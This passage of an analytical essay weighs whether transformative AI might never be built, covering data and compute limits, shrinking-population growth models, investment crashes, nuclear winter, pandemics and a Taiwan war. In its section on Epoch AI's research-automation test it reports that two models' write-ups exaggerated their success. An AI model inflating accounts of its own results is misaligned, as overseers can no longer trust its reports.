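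We also can't tell from the brain whether anything could be much more intelligent than a person. Dettmers argues that humans have already reached a physical limit, since a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply a baby with a larger brain. That may explain why our brains stopped growing, but digestion doesn't limit a data centre's energy supply. Transformative AI also doesn't have to be smarter than people. A very large number of tireless AI scientists of ordinary ability would probably be enough.

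### Data, power, chips and checkable tasks

Most technical doubts about AI concern today's methods, which depend on huge amounts of text and computing power.

The supply of text for training models is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, where a token is a word or part of one. If developers' use of text kept growing on trend, they would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In a July 2026 interview, Toby Ord added that each new year of books and scientific papers contributes very little compared with what already exists. Developers can have models generate more data, which works best when a computer can check the results.

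Power and chips probably allow more growth than text does. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computing GPT-4 needed, would be feasible by 2030. They expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits.

Rapid growth in training compute can't continue for long, because money would also run out. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, a single run in ten years would cost $59 trillion, about half of the world's current annual output. Ord points out that part of the early growth in compute came from using existing chip factories, and that new ones take years to build. He expects each tenfold increase in compute to take longer than the one before.

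Ord is also concerned that models can practise only some kinds of task. They became much better at mathematics and programming by trying a problem many times, checking each answer automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. Most jobs have no such check. Ord says an AI learning to run a café in this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Simulations could replace some of the failed cafés, and a model might transfer what it learned from mathematics to other work. But if neither helps much, AI could become superhuman at any task a computer can mark and remain mediocre at the rest. That might still be transformative, because some of the tasks a computer can mark, such as designing chips or proteins, are very valuable.

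Current models also stop learning once their training ends. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) says that AI systems still cannot learn as humans do. It proposes a design that combines learning by watching with learning by doing and switches between them as needed. Many critics of today's methods hope to replace them with better ones, so they predict that transformative AI will be delayed rather than never built.

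Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a century away. If he splits the remaining 20 per cent equally between earlier and later dates, he gives about a one in ten chance that it takes even longer. He thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, researchers may need new ideas that they can't produce on a schedule.

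### The evidence from 2026

The year's results are evidence against the claim that AI has already reached its limits. Williams reported that in November Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis. Another system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, by linking two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

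Benchmark scores didn't level off either. In November, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The previous record was 169, and the new score was above the earlier trend. Almost a year ago, Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years. He could still turn out to be right in 2027, but so far there is no sign of the plateau he thought might be starting.

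AI did worse when it had to invent something new in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented. The models hadn't seen the human method, and they spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully match it.

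Ord's point about checkable tasks explains part of this contrast. A computer can check a proof line by line, so mathematics suits current training methods. But a computer can also measure whether a new training method works, so the models in Epoch's test did not fail because their answers couldn't be checked. Each experiment was slow and expensive, and the models' ideas may not have been good enough. Ord suspects that current models are weak at this kind of invention. He says the same about mathematics, where people still decide which questions are interesting and create new fields.

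Epoch's test is good evidence against AI improving itself without human help very soon. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress will stop permanently, because human researchers invented the method that the models failed to match, and they can keep inventing others.

The benchmark records have the opposite weakness, because they show that AI is still improving but not how much further it has to go. As Ord says, after models master each test, there may be one or ten more layers of ability left to master.

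### Why every method would have to fail

If language models stop improving, researchers will try something else. They might design models that keep learning after they are deployed, train robots in simulated worlds, or evolve programs by trial and error. Technical limits would permanently prevent transformative AI only if all these methods failed, along with every method people think of later.

Suppose there are five possible methods of building transformative AI, each with an 80 per cent chance of never working. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten methods, it falls to about 11 per cent. Someone can therefore be pessimistic about each method and still expect at least one to succeed.

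The methods' chances of failure probably aren't independent, because some obstacles would affect several methods at once. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, all ten fail for the same reason. The arguments from Gödel, complex systems and intractability matter so much here because they would rule out every method, though their critics have the better case. Without an obstacle common to every method, a permanent technical halt would require many separate failures, which is very unlikely.

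Copying the brain is the hardest method to rule out because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would then trace every neuron and connection, and a computer would simulate the whole network. Scientists have mapped the entire brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

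A wiring map isn't a working copy of a brain, however, because it doesn't fully show how strong each connection is, how the connections change as the brain learns, or what hormones and other chemicals do. Rapaport warns that a copy might also have to include the parts of the brain that manage the body, since they may affect how we think. Landgrebe and Smith go much further and consider mind uploading a waste of time, as Simon (2023) notes in a review of their book.

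Copying a brain could easily take a century or more. But it would fail permanently only if we could never measure or reproduce some feature the brain needs to think. Penrose's quantum processes might be such a feature, but if they exist, ordinary matter in every human head already produces them.

If people keep working on a problem, its difficulty alone will delay a solution rather than prevent one. Neural networks fell out of favour after 1969 but are now the basis of every leading AI model. A technical obstacle would be more likely to last if the field shrank until nobody was left to work on it.

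## The case that economic growth will end first

The world may eventually run short of people to do research. Women in most rich countries already have too few children to keep the population steady, and birth rates are falling in poorer countries too. Some economists think a shrinking population would bring growth and invention almost to a stop. If that happened before anyone built transformative AI, the technology might never be built, even without a ban.

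A financial crash could end the current spending on AI much sooner, but its effects are less likely to be permanent because the researchers would still be alive and free to start again.

### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Economists attribute long-run growth mainly to new ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Ten times as many farmers need ten times as many tractors, but still only one tractor design. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population adds to that stock faster.

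Each advance also takes more work than the one before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially, while results per researcher had fallen sharply. By then, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers, which would be much harder with fewer people to hire.

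### Jones's model of a shrinking population

Most growth models assume that the population is constant or growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) worked out what happens if it shrinks instead. He treats everyone as a part-time researcher. If *A* is the level of technology and *N* is the population, technology grows at the rate *aN*/*A*ᵇ, where *a* measures how productive people are at research and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones sets *b* at about 3, based on case studies by Bloom and colleagues. With that value, each time technology doubles, the growth rate that the same number of people can achieve falls to an eighth of what it was.

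Suppose the population starts at *N*₀ and falls for ever at the rate *n*.

1. A rise of 1 per cent in *A* is a rise of about *b* per cent in *A*ᵇ. So if *A* grows at the rate *aN*/*A*ᵇ, then *A*ᵇ increases by *abN* each year.
2. The population keeps shrinking, so the total amount of future research is finite. Adding up *N* over all future years gives *N*₀/*n*. With *n* at 0.5 per cent, that equals 200 years of work by the starting population.
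3. *A*ᵇ can therefore never rise by more than *abN*₀/*n*.
4. The growth rate at the start is *g* = *aN*₀/*A*₀ᵇ. Substituting this into the third step gives a ceiling on technology of *A*₀ × (1 + *bg*/*n*)^(1/*b*).

This is Jones's published result for the case where twice as many people do twice as much research. If technology is growing at 1 per cent a year when the population begins to fall by 0.5 per cent a year, and *b* is 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 7 (about 1.91) times the starting level, so technology never doubles again. It gets halfway to the ceiling in about 86 years, and after a century it is growing by less than 0.2 per cent a year.

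The table shows the ceiling for other rates of decline. The second column gives the number of children per woman that would eventually cause each decline, assuming a generation lasts 30 years and 2.1 children per woman would keep the population steady. The last column shows how much higher the ceiling would be if ideas didn't get harder to find.

| Yearly fall in population | Children per woman | Ceiling on technology (*b* = 3) | Ceiling if ideas stay equally easy to find (*b* = 0) |
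|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.95 | 2.4 times today's level | 55 times |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 1.9 times | 7.4 times |
| 1% | 1.55 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 1.15 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

Jones considers several ways incomes might keep rising as the population shrinks. A smaller population inherits more machines and buildings per person, which could raise incomes. But that works only if the population shrinks faster than the machines wear out, and machines lose perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of their value a year while populations shrink by 1 per cent or less. Better education doesn't solve the problem either. Jones told Stanford's business school that one highly educated person could hardly replace a billion people who include an Einstein.

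Governments could pay people to have more children, but Jones finds they might act too late. As the population falls, each remaining person has more knowledge to draw on, and the ideas another child might contribute add less and less to it. Past a certain point, even a planner who counted the full value of those ideas would choose a shrinking population. In Jones's main example, that point comes when productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1 per cent a year.

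If the world's knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off. Jones mentions Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years.

Even without such losses, a ceiling on technology in general might not prevent transformative AI. In the worked example, technology still improves by 91 per cent, as much as in 65 years of steady growth at 1 per cent, and people do as much further research as the starting population would do in 200 years. The ceiling would permanently prevent transformative AI only if building it required more than that, which is harder to believe now that AI systems have begun helping to prove famous theorems.

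Jones says his results are not a forecast, and the argument for a permanent end to growth holds only if the population declines for an extremely long time. A population of 10 billion that falls by 0.5 per cent a year takes about 4,600 years to reach one person. Research would effectively cease well before then, which would satisfy the exception in Bostrom's completion conjecture. But birth rates would have to stay low in every surviving culture for all those centuries.

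### When will the population peak?

The UN's latest projections show the world's population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (*WPP2024 Key Messages*, 2024), then falling to 10.2 billion in 2100 (UN, 2024). The fall of roughly 0.06 per cent a year is far slower than in any row of the table, so on these figures the decline Jones describes would hardly have begun by the end of the century.

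The UN may be overestimating future births. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) cites UN estimates that women had an average of 4.98 children in 1960 and 2.25 in 2024. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the average is already too low to keep the population steady. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does. One of their reasons is that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected.

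Those missing births are good evidence that the UN's figures for the 37 countries are too high. The date of 2056 is less certain, because it also depends on how many children billions of people in other countries decide to have over the next 30 years. But the UN has been lowering its forecasts, and its figure for 2100 is 700 million below what it expected a decade earlier.

It is also hard to see what would raise birth rates again. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report that fertility is trending downward in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, and levelling off in none of those 219. They suspect that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. Small changes in behaviour have large effects because people can only have whole numbers of children. If half of women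 have one child instead of two, the average falls by 0.5.

Singapore's fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Aris reports that the government has committed nearly S$7 billion to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, which will test whether such spending can raise the rate.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects a long interruption in progress. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people find new ideas at a rate roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. If the economy shrank to a fifth of its peak, the rate of innovation would fall to a fifth or less. With fewer customers to share the cost of expensive factories, companies would also abandon some methods that made large-scale production cheap. Innovation would not fully recover until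 the economy had regained its old size.

One reader objected that this describes slower innovation, not a halt. Hanson later explained that each year's work becomes a shrinking share of all the work already done, so the percentage improvement approaches zero. That is correct, but building AI takes a finite amount of further work, which people can complete even at a slow pace if they continue long enough.

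In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the economy keeps growing for about 30 years and then shrinks for ever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite total, so he calculates how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, this takes *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

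Hanson assumes that the economy doubles about every 24 years during normal growth. If it then halves every 60 years after its peak, the decline produces as much innovation as 43 years of normal growth. Adding the 30 years of growth before the peak gives 73 years' worth. The total is 58 years' worth if the economy halves every 30 years, and 92 if it halves every 120. He doubts that more careful estimates would change the total much, and expects "no more than a century's worth."

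He accepts that cheap human-level AI could prevent the pause if it arrived early enough, since machines would replace the missing workers. But he thinks building it in time would be "quite a challenge", and points out that policies to slow AI would make the deadline harder to meet. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, also on Overcoming Bias, he calls AI arriving first an "off chance".

This pessimism depends on Hanson's view that human-level AI is very far away. Shortly after GPT-3's release, he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that his median date was about 2150, and that he was fairly sure it wouldn't come within 30 years. Exciting demonstrations had led him to leave graduate school in the 1980s to do AI research, and he had seen similar ones in every decade since. He preferred to judge progress by AI's earnings, which were a tiny share of what human workers earned,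 and that share was growing very slowly.

His caution about demonstrations was sensible, but AI systems have since produced major mathematical results and written software that companies pay for, so the date of 2150 now looks much less likely. Hanson, however, said in an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he had come to "fear and maybe even expect" a longer wait for the AI future he once described.

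Even if he is right about all of this, the result would be a delay rather than a permanent halt. He expects several centuries of decline, followed by new growth led by groups that have many children.

### Groups with high birth rates

Hanson has in mind small, inward-looking groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups had one million members and doubled every 25 years, while the rest of the population started at 9 billion and shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, the groups would outnumber everyone else after about 280 years. Jones's ceiling would then no longer apply, because it holds only if the population keeps shrinking.

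The groups might not keep growing like that. Some children leave, and the ones who stay may want smaller families once they have to earn a living in a modern economy. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick predict, in a passage from their paper that Buzz Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, that very religious societies will probably be the only ones to sustain 1.8 children per woman, which would still be too few to keep a population from shrinking. But a whole society is much more mixed than an Amish district, and a few small groups with large families would be enough to reverse the decline eventually.

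A larger population would restart AI research only if some of its members wanted to. Hanson expects the groups to discard many present-day values and inventions, and people who had prospered for centuries without new technology might see no reason to develop it. Transformative AI would then remain unbuilt because people refused on moral grounds, for as long as every large community agreed. The Amish in the 24th century would still inherit papers on how to train neural networks, unless somebody had destroyed them.

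### Replacing the missing researchers

Jones's model holds the share of people working in research fixed, but societies can choose to raise it. If one person in a thousand works in research today, a world with a tenth of the population could keep the same number of researchers by employing one person in a hundred. If the population shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, this tenfold increase would offset 460 years of population decline. The share can only rise so far, because not everyone has the talent for research and an ageing population needs more carers. One of Hanson's readers thought better institutions would produce more innovation even with far fewer people.

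AI could help long before it became transformative. If AI tools made every researcher twice as productive, *g* in Jones's formula would double, and the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 1.91 to 2.35. A tenfold increase in productivity would raise it to 3.9. A single improvement can only raise the ceiling, but tools that raised each researcher's output by at least 0.5 per cent every year would remove it, because they would offset the fall in population.

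Chad Jones accepts that AI might keep living standards rising as the population falls. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he has studied what happens when machines take over research. Benjamin Jones explained their reasoning in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. People take decades to raise, but an economy can keep using its output to build more machines. In their model, if machines do all the research, better technology speeds up discovery, and growth can accelerate without limit.

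He added that tasks nobody can automate may hold everything else back. Farm machinery made sugar beet so cheap that it became a tiny part of the economy, and spending shifted to work that was harder to improve, such as health care and teaching. Similarly, if AI can generate a thousand hypotheses a day but only people can run the experiments, a shortage of people will still slow research.

An AI that did everything human scientists do would probably already meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so fully automated research couldn't end stagnation while transformative AI remained unbuilt. The argument therefore depends on more limited AI tools, which already exist. Modest help from them may be enough, since even the doubling of productivity in the example would let technology double again.

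### Whether AI would arrive first

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, which is 18 years before the earlier of the two population peaks and more than 45 years before the UN's. Transformative AI could also still be built after the peak. If the population then fell by 0.5 per cent a year, it would still be at 78 per cent of its peak fifty years later, which on the UN's dates would be in the 2130s.

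Ageing could slow research sooner, because young people tend to innovate more and there will be fewer of them. But population decline could prevent transformative AI only if AI turned out to be much harder to build than most people working on it expect. Ord sees a substantial chance that it will arrive very late, in which case the size of the population in 2150 could matter a great deal.

Population forecasts that far ahead are weak evidence. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner recalls hearing Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, warn of overpopulation, a fear that soon looked mistaken. Sumner can't think of a good reason why today's pessimists about fertility would be wrong too, but he argues that AI might make prediction impossible. If robots did most of the work, people might have large families because they had the time and money, or even fewer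 children because they had so much else to enjoy.

### An investment collapse

A collapse in AI investment could come within a few years and wouldn't require any change in the population. Developers are building data centres because they expect much larger revenues later. If those revenues fall short, lenders may refuse to finance the next round of construction. Developers would then cancel chip orders, chip-makers would postpone new factories, and nobody would pay for the largest training runs.

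Investors have lost fortunes on important technologies before. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, and many planned lines never opened. Yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000 in roughly the same period, as companies finished lines they had already begun. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell by 78 per cent between 2000 and 2002. Telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and new owners used them to carry internet traffic over the following decade. AI research has also recovered from funding lulls.

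In each case the investors were wrong about when the profits would come or who would earn them, but the technology was still useful. Engineers kept their knowledge, and new companies could buy equipment cheaply from failed ones. We should be a little careful with these examples, since people remember the railways and the internet partly because they succeeded. A crash in AI investment would leave less behind than the crash in railway investment did, because track lasts for decades and an AI chip may be obsolete in five years. The buildings and power lines would last longer than the chips, and copies of the models and research papers could last indefinitely.

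Suppose a crash cuts the largest training budgets by 90 per cent. If better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could afford to reach the same ability about two years later, even if chips didn't get any cheaper. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because fewer researchers would have jobs. At a tenth of the old rate, the delay would be about 21 years.

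A crash of this kind would become a permanent halt only if improvement stopped completely, and for that to happen, universities, governments and hobbyists would have to give up along with the investors. Governments have the least reason to give up, since one that wanted AI for its armed forces could buy a bankrupt company's data centres for a fraction of their original cost and hire its staff.

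## The case that another catastrophe will come first

A nuclear war or an engineered plague could kill the engineers who build AI and leave the data centres without electricity. If that happened before anyone built transformative AI, and people never recovered, development would stop permanently, even without a treaty or inspectors. When an AI company goes bankrupt, by contrast, its engineers find other jobs and somebody buys its data centres, so the work can continue.

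### How bad it would have to be

Extinction would prevent transformative AI from ever being built. So would a permanent collapse, in which the survivors farm or hunt and never do research again. A collapse followed by recovery would only delay transformative AI, even if the recovery took thousands of years. Damage to the chip supply would also cause a delay, but probably a much shorter one, because the universities, the power stations and most of the people would remain.

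Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local. When Rome fell, Chinese engineers went on inventing. A global collapse would be new, though he thinks humanity could survive even a plague that killed everyone who caught it, if some groups quarantined themselves in time. He considers a disaster that people can recover from a small setback for humanity, even if it kills a huge number of people.

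Forecasters usually ask about smaller disasters. Several surveys define a catastrophe as anything that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million deaths, about ten times as many as in the Second World War. But more than seven billion people could survive, probably including most of the world's AI researchers.

### Estimates of extinction and collapse

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopian society might well build transformative AI, so his figures may slightly overstate the chance that these catastrophes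 would permanently prevent it.

These are Ord's personal judgements. He warns against treating them as precise and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that even this range sounds too confident, because estimates on such uncertain questions could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Rose Hadshar reports that those who predicted others' answers best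 also thought extinction less likely. Their success may show good judgement, but superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, which would help them guess one another's answers.

The table compares Ord's figures with the tournament's median forecasts. The nuclear forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and Bridget Williams reports the pandemic forecasts. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

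| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists in each risk: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pandemics, engineered or natural | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war. On pandemics, Ord's figure is about 275 times theirs, and the evidence doesn't show which is closer. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups that study existential risk, whose members are probably more worried than most biologists. The organisers also kept the pandemic question out of the team debates, in case someone's reasoning gave an attacker ideas, so participants didn't have to defend their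 estimates.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been extremely rare or have never happened, which is a reason to distrust all such forecasts.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives higher figures for all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. But those figures include extinction caused by AI, which wouldn't count as a permanent halt if the AI was transformative. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 3 per cent.

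Newer surveys cover smaller disasters. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, so a disaster of that size would hardly slow AI development unless the bombs fell on the places that make chips.

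The most recent figures are from May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that, by 2100, more than 10 per cent of people would die within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert put the chance at 15 per cent if AI progressed rapidly, with AI causing most of the risk. Slow AI progress is more relevant here because it leaves more time for something else to go wrong. In that scenario, the experts' median estimates were 2 per cent for the chance of an AI catastrophe and about 30 per cent for AI's share of the total risk. Those medians imply a total risk of very roughly 7 per cent, of which about 5 points come from other causes.

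### Nuclear winter

The smoke from a nuclear war might kill far more people than the bombs would. Burning cities would send soot high into the air, where sunlight would heat it and make it rise into the stratosphere. Rain can't wash soot out of the stratosphere, so the soot could block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and harvests would fail, even in countries that had stayed out of the war.

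In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the famine that would follow a nuclear war. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would starve more than five billion people if it put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion. These estimates could be too high, because the researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food and that farmers wouldn't adapt, for instance by planting hardier crops. But they also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

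The soot would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even an India-Pakistan war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of extra deaths from ultraviolet light, far fewer than the famine would cause.

If models of nuclear winter are right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit would still ruin itself. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) calls this "Self-Assured Destruction", but adds that nobody knows how much smoke the fires would produce or how high it would rise. Some participants in the 2022 tournament doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter. They questioned whether volcanic eruptions are a good guide to burning cities, and noted that many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control. One team said it couldn't tell whether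 the campaigning had influenced the models or resulted from them.

Even if Xia and colleagues are right, well over a billion people would survive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants expected a great-power war to hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and remote Pacific islands would make poor targets. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation.

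He also thinks nuclear risk has risen since he wrote the book. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and he expected stockpiles to grow. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) adds that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some states without nuclear weapons have reconsidered whether to acquire them. Larger arsenals in more countries make a war more likely and more destructive, but the arsenals would have to be much larger before a war could reach everyone.

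### Engineered pandemics

A virus can spread to places that nobody would bomb. Bostrom worries that someone could design one as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV. The attacker would still have to infect every island, research station and isolated village before people there heard the news and closed themselves off.

Participants in the tournament disagreed about who would use a biological weapon. Some argued that a state gains little from a weapon it can't aim, and already has bullets, poisons and bombs. Others argued that a state without nuclear weapons might want a plague as a deterrent, and that a group that wanted to kill everyone wouldn't care about aim. Ord expects that very few people will ever want to kill everyone, but he worries that as biology gets cheaper, more people will be able to, which raises the chance that one of them has the motive.

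Past epidemics provide little evidence about the chance of a plague that nearly wipes out humanity. According to Williams, the teams' most common estimate from past epidemics was a 0.3 to 0.35 per cent chance each year of a disease killing over 1 per cent of humanity within five years. That works out at 20 to 24 per cent by 2100, although most participants thought modern medicine had lowered the risk. Even a disease that killed a dozen times that share of humanity would not come close to causing extinction.

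Defences are improving as well. Before Covid, the fastest development of a new vaccine took about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing machines that could detect an unknown virus in waste water or airport air before anyone fell ill. His estimate of 1 in 30 looks high for extinction alone, given how many isolated groups a virus would have to reach. It is easier to accept if a much smaller plague could cause a collapse that people never recovered from.

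### Could the survivors rebuild?

Population figures support Bostrom's doubt that a collapse would be permanent. He puts the world's population at about 5 million when farming began, 200 million in the year 1 and a billion in 1835. If 95 per cent of people died today, about 410 million would remain, about twice as many as in the year 1.

The table shows how long the survivors would take to reach a billion again. The slower growth rate is close to the average from the beginning of farming to the year 1.

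| Survivors | Growth of 0.5% a year | Growth of 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million (5% of people) | 180 years | 1,800 years |
| 82 million (1%) | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 8.2 million (0.1%) | 960 years | 9,600 years |
| 5,000 | 2,400 years | 24,000 years |

Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. Hadshar's comparison includes Ord's estimate that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects in about a century. At that rate, the risk over 24,000 years is about 2.4 per cent. Five thousand people would be much easier to wipe out than eight billion, but a group that survived its first few generations would probably have time to recover.

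The survivors would also have a head start. They would know that germs cause disease and that electricity can do work, and they could read about both in millions of surviving textbooks. AI research might not last as well as medical knowledge, because people mostly publish it online and hard drives fail within decades. Someone would then have to reinvent neural networks, perhaps from a few printed books.

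Rebuilding industry would be harder the second time, because we have already burned the coal and mined the ores that were easiest to reach. Pessimists reply that this would make it impossible to repeat the Industrial Revolution. But coal reserves would last more than a century at today's rate of mining, some of them are close to the surface, and a much smaller population would need far less. Brazilian companies still make iron with charcoal, and rivers can drive turbines. Survivors could also take copper and aluminium from ruined cities in a purer form than any ore, though much of the steel would rust if they waited for centuries.

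Skills are harder to preserve than metals. In the 2000s the United States wanted to make more Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, and found that it no longer knew how. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers needed years to work it out again, even with a superpower's resources. Survivors of a global collapse would face the same problem in thousands of industries at once.

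Each of these obstacles could delay recovery by centuries, but it would prevent recovery permanently only if nobody ever overcame it. Bostrom also considers the possibility that civilisation recovers and collapses again indefinitely. He thinks this would need a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced society but never strong enough to kill everyone. A weakness that some societies could avoid wouldn't be enough, because one of them would eventually escape the cycle. If each new civilisation had an even chance of building transformative AI before it collapsed, the chance of five in a row failing would be only about 3 per cent.

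### A war over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan could severely delay AI without any general collapse, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. The median expert in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade the island by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Even a conventional war could ruin the chip factories. A blockade might stop production without any fighting, since the factories depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts.

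TSMC's first factory in Arizona gives a rough idea of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip factories. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. The company had experienced engineers, and ASML could supply the machines. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories outside Taiwan that they could expand. If only Taiwan's factories were lost, the industry might recover in five to ten years.

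If the war also destroyed ASML and its main suppliers, the delay would be longer. ASML delivered prototypes of its most advanced type of machine in 2006, and chip-makers didn't use the technology in mass production until about 2019. Engineers who know that a design works can copy it faster than others invented it, so 10 to 20 years seems a reasonable guess for the delay. After a global collapse, the best comparison may be the 75 years between the first transistor in 1947 and NVIDIA's H100 chip in 2022. Survivors would know what to aim for, but they would first need to rebuild an industrial economy, and they would have fewer engineers and customers.

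AI could keep improving in the meantime. Chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep working for several years. If better algorithms continued to cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, after five years one chip could do what took 243 before the war. At half that pace, the gain would still be about sixteenfold. Governments might also spend more on AI for their armed forces. According to Hadshar, one team in the 2022 tournament noted that a war could halt AI development but an arms race could speed it up.

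### A catastrophe caused by weaker AI

If a plague made with help from a weaker AI killed everyone, transformative AI would never be built. Biologists take a smaller version of this threat seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

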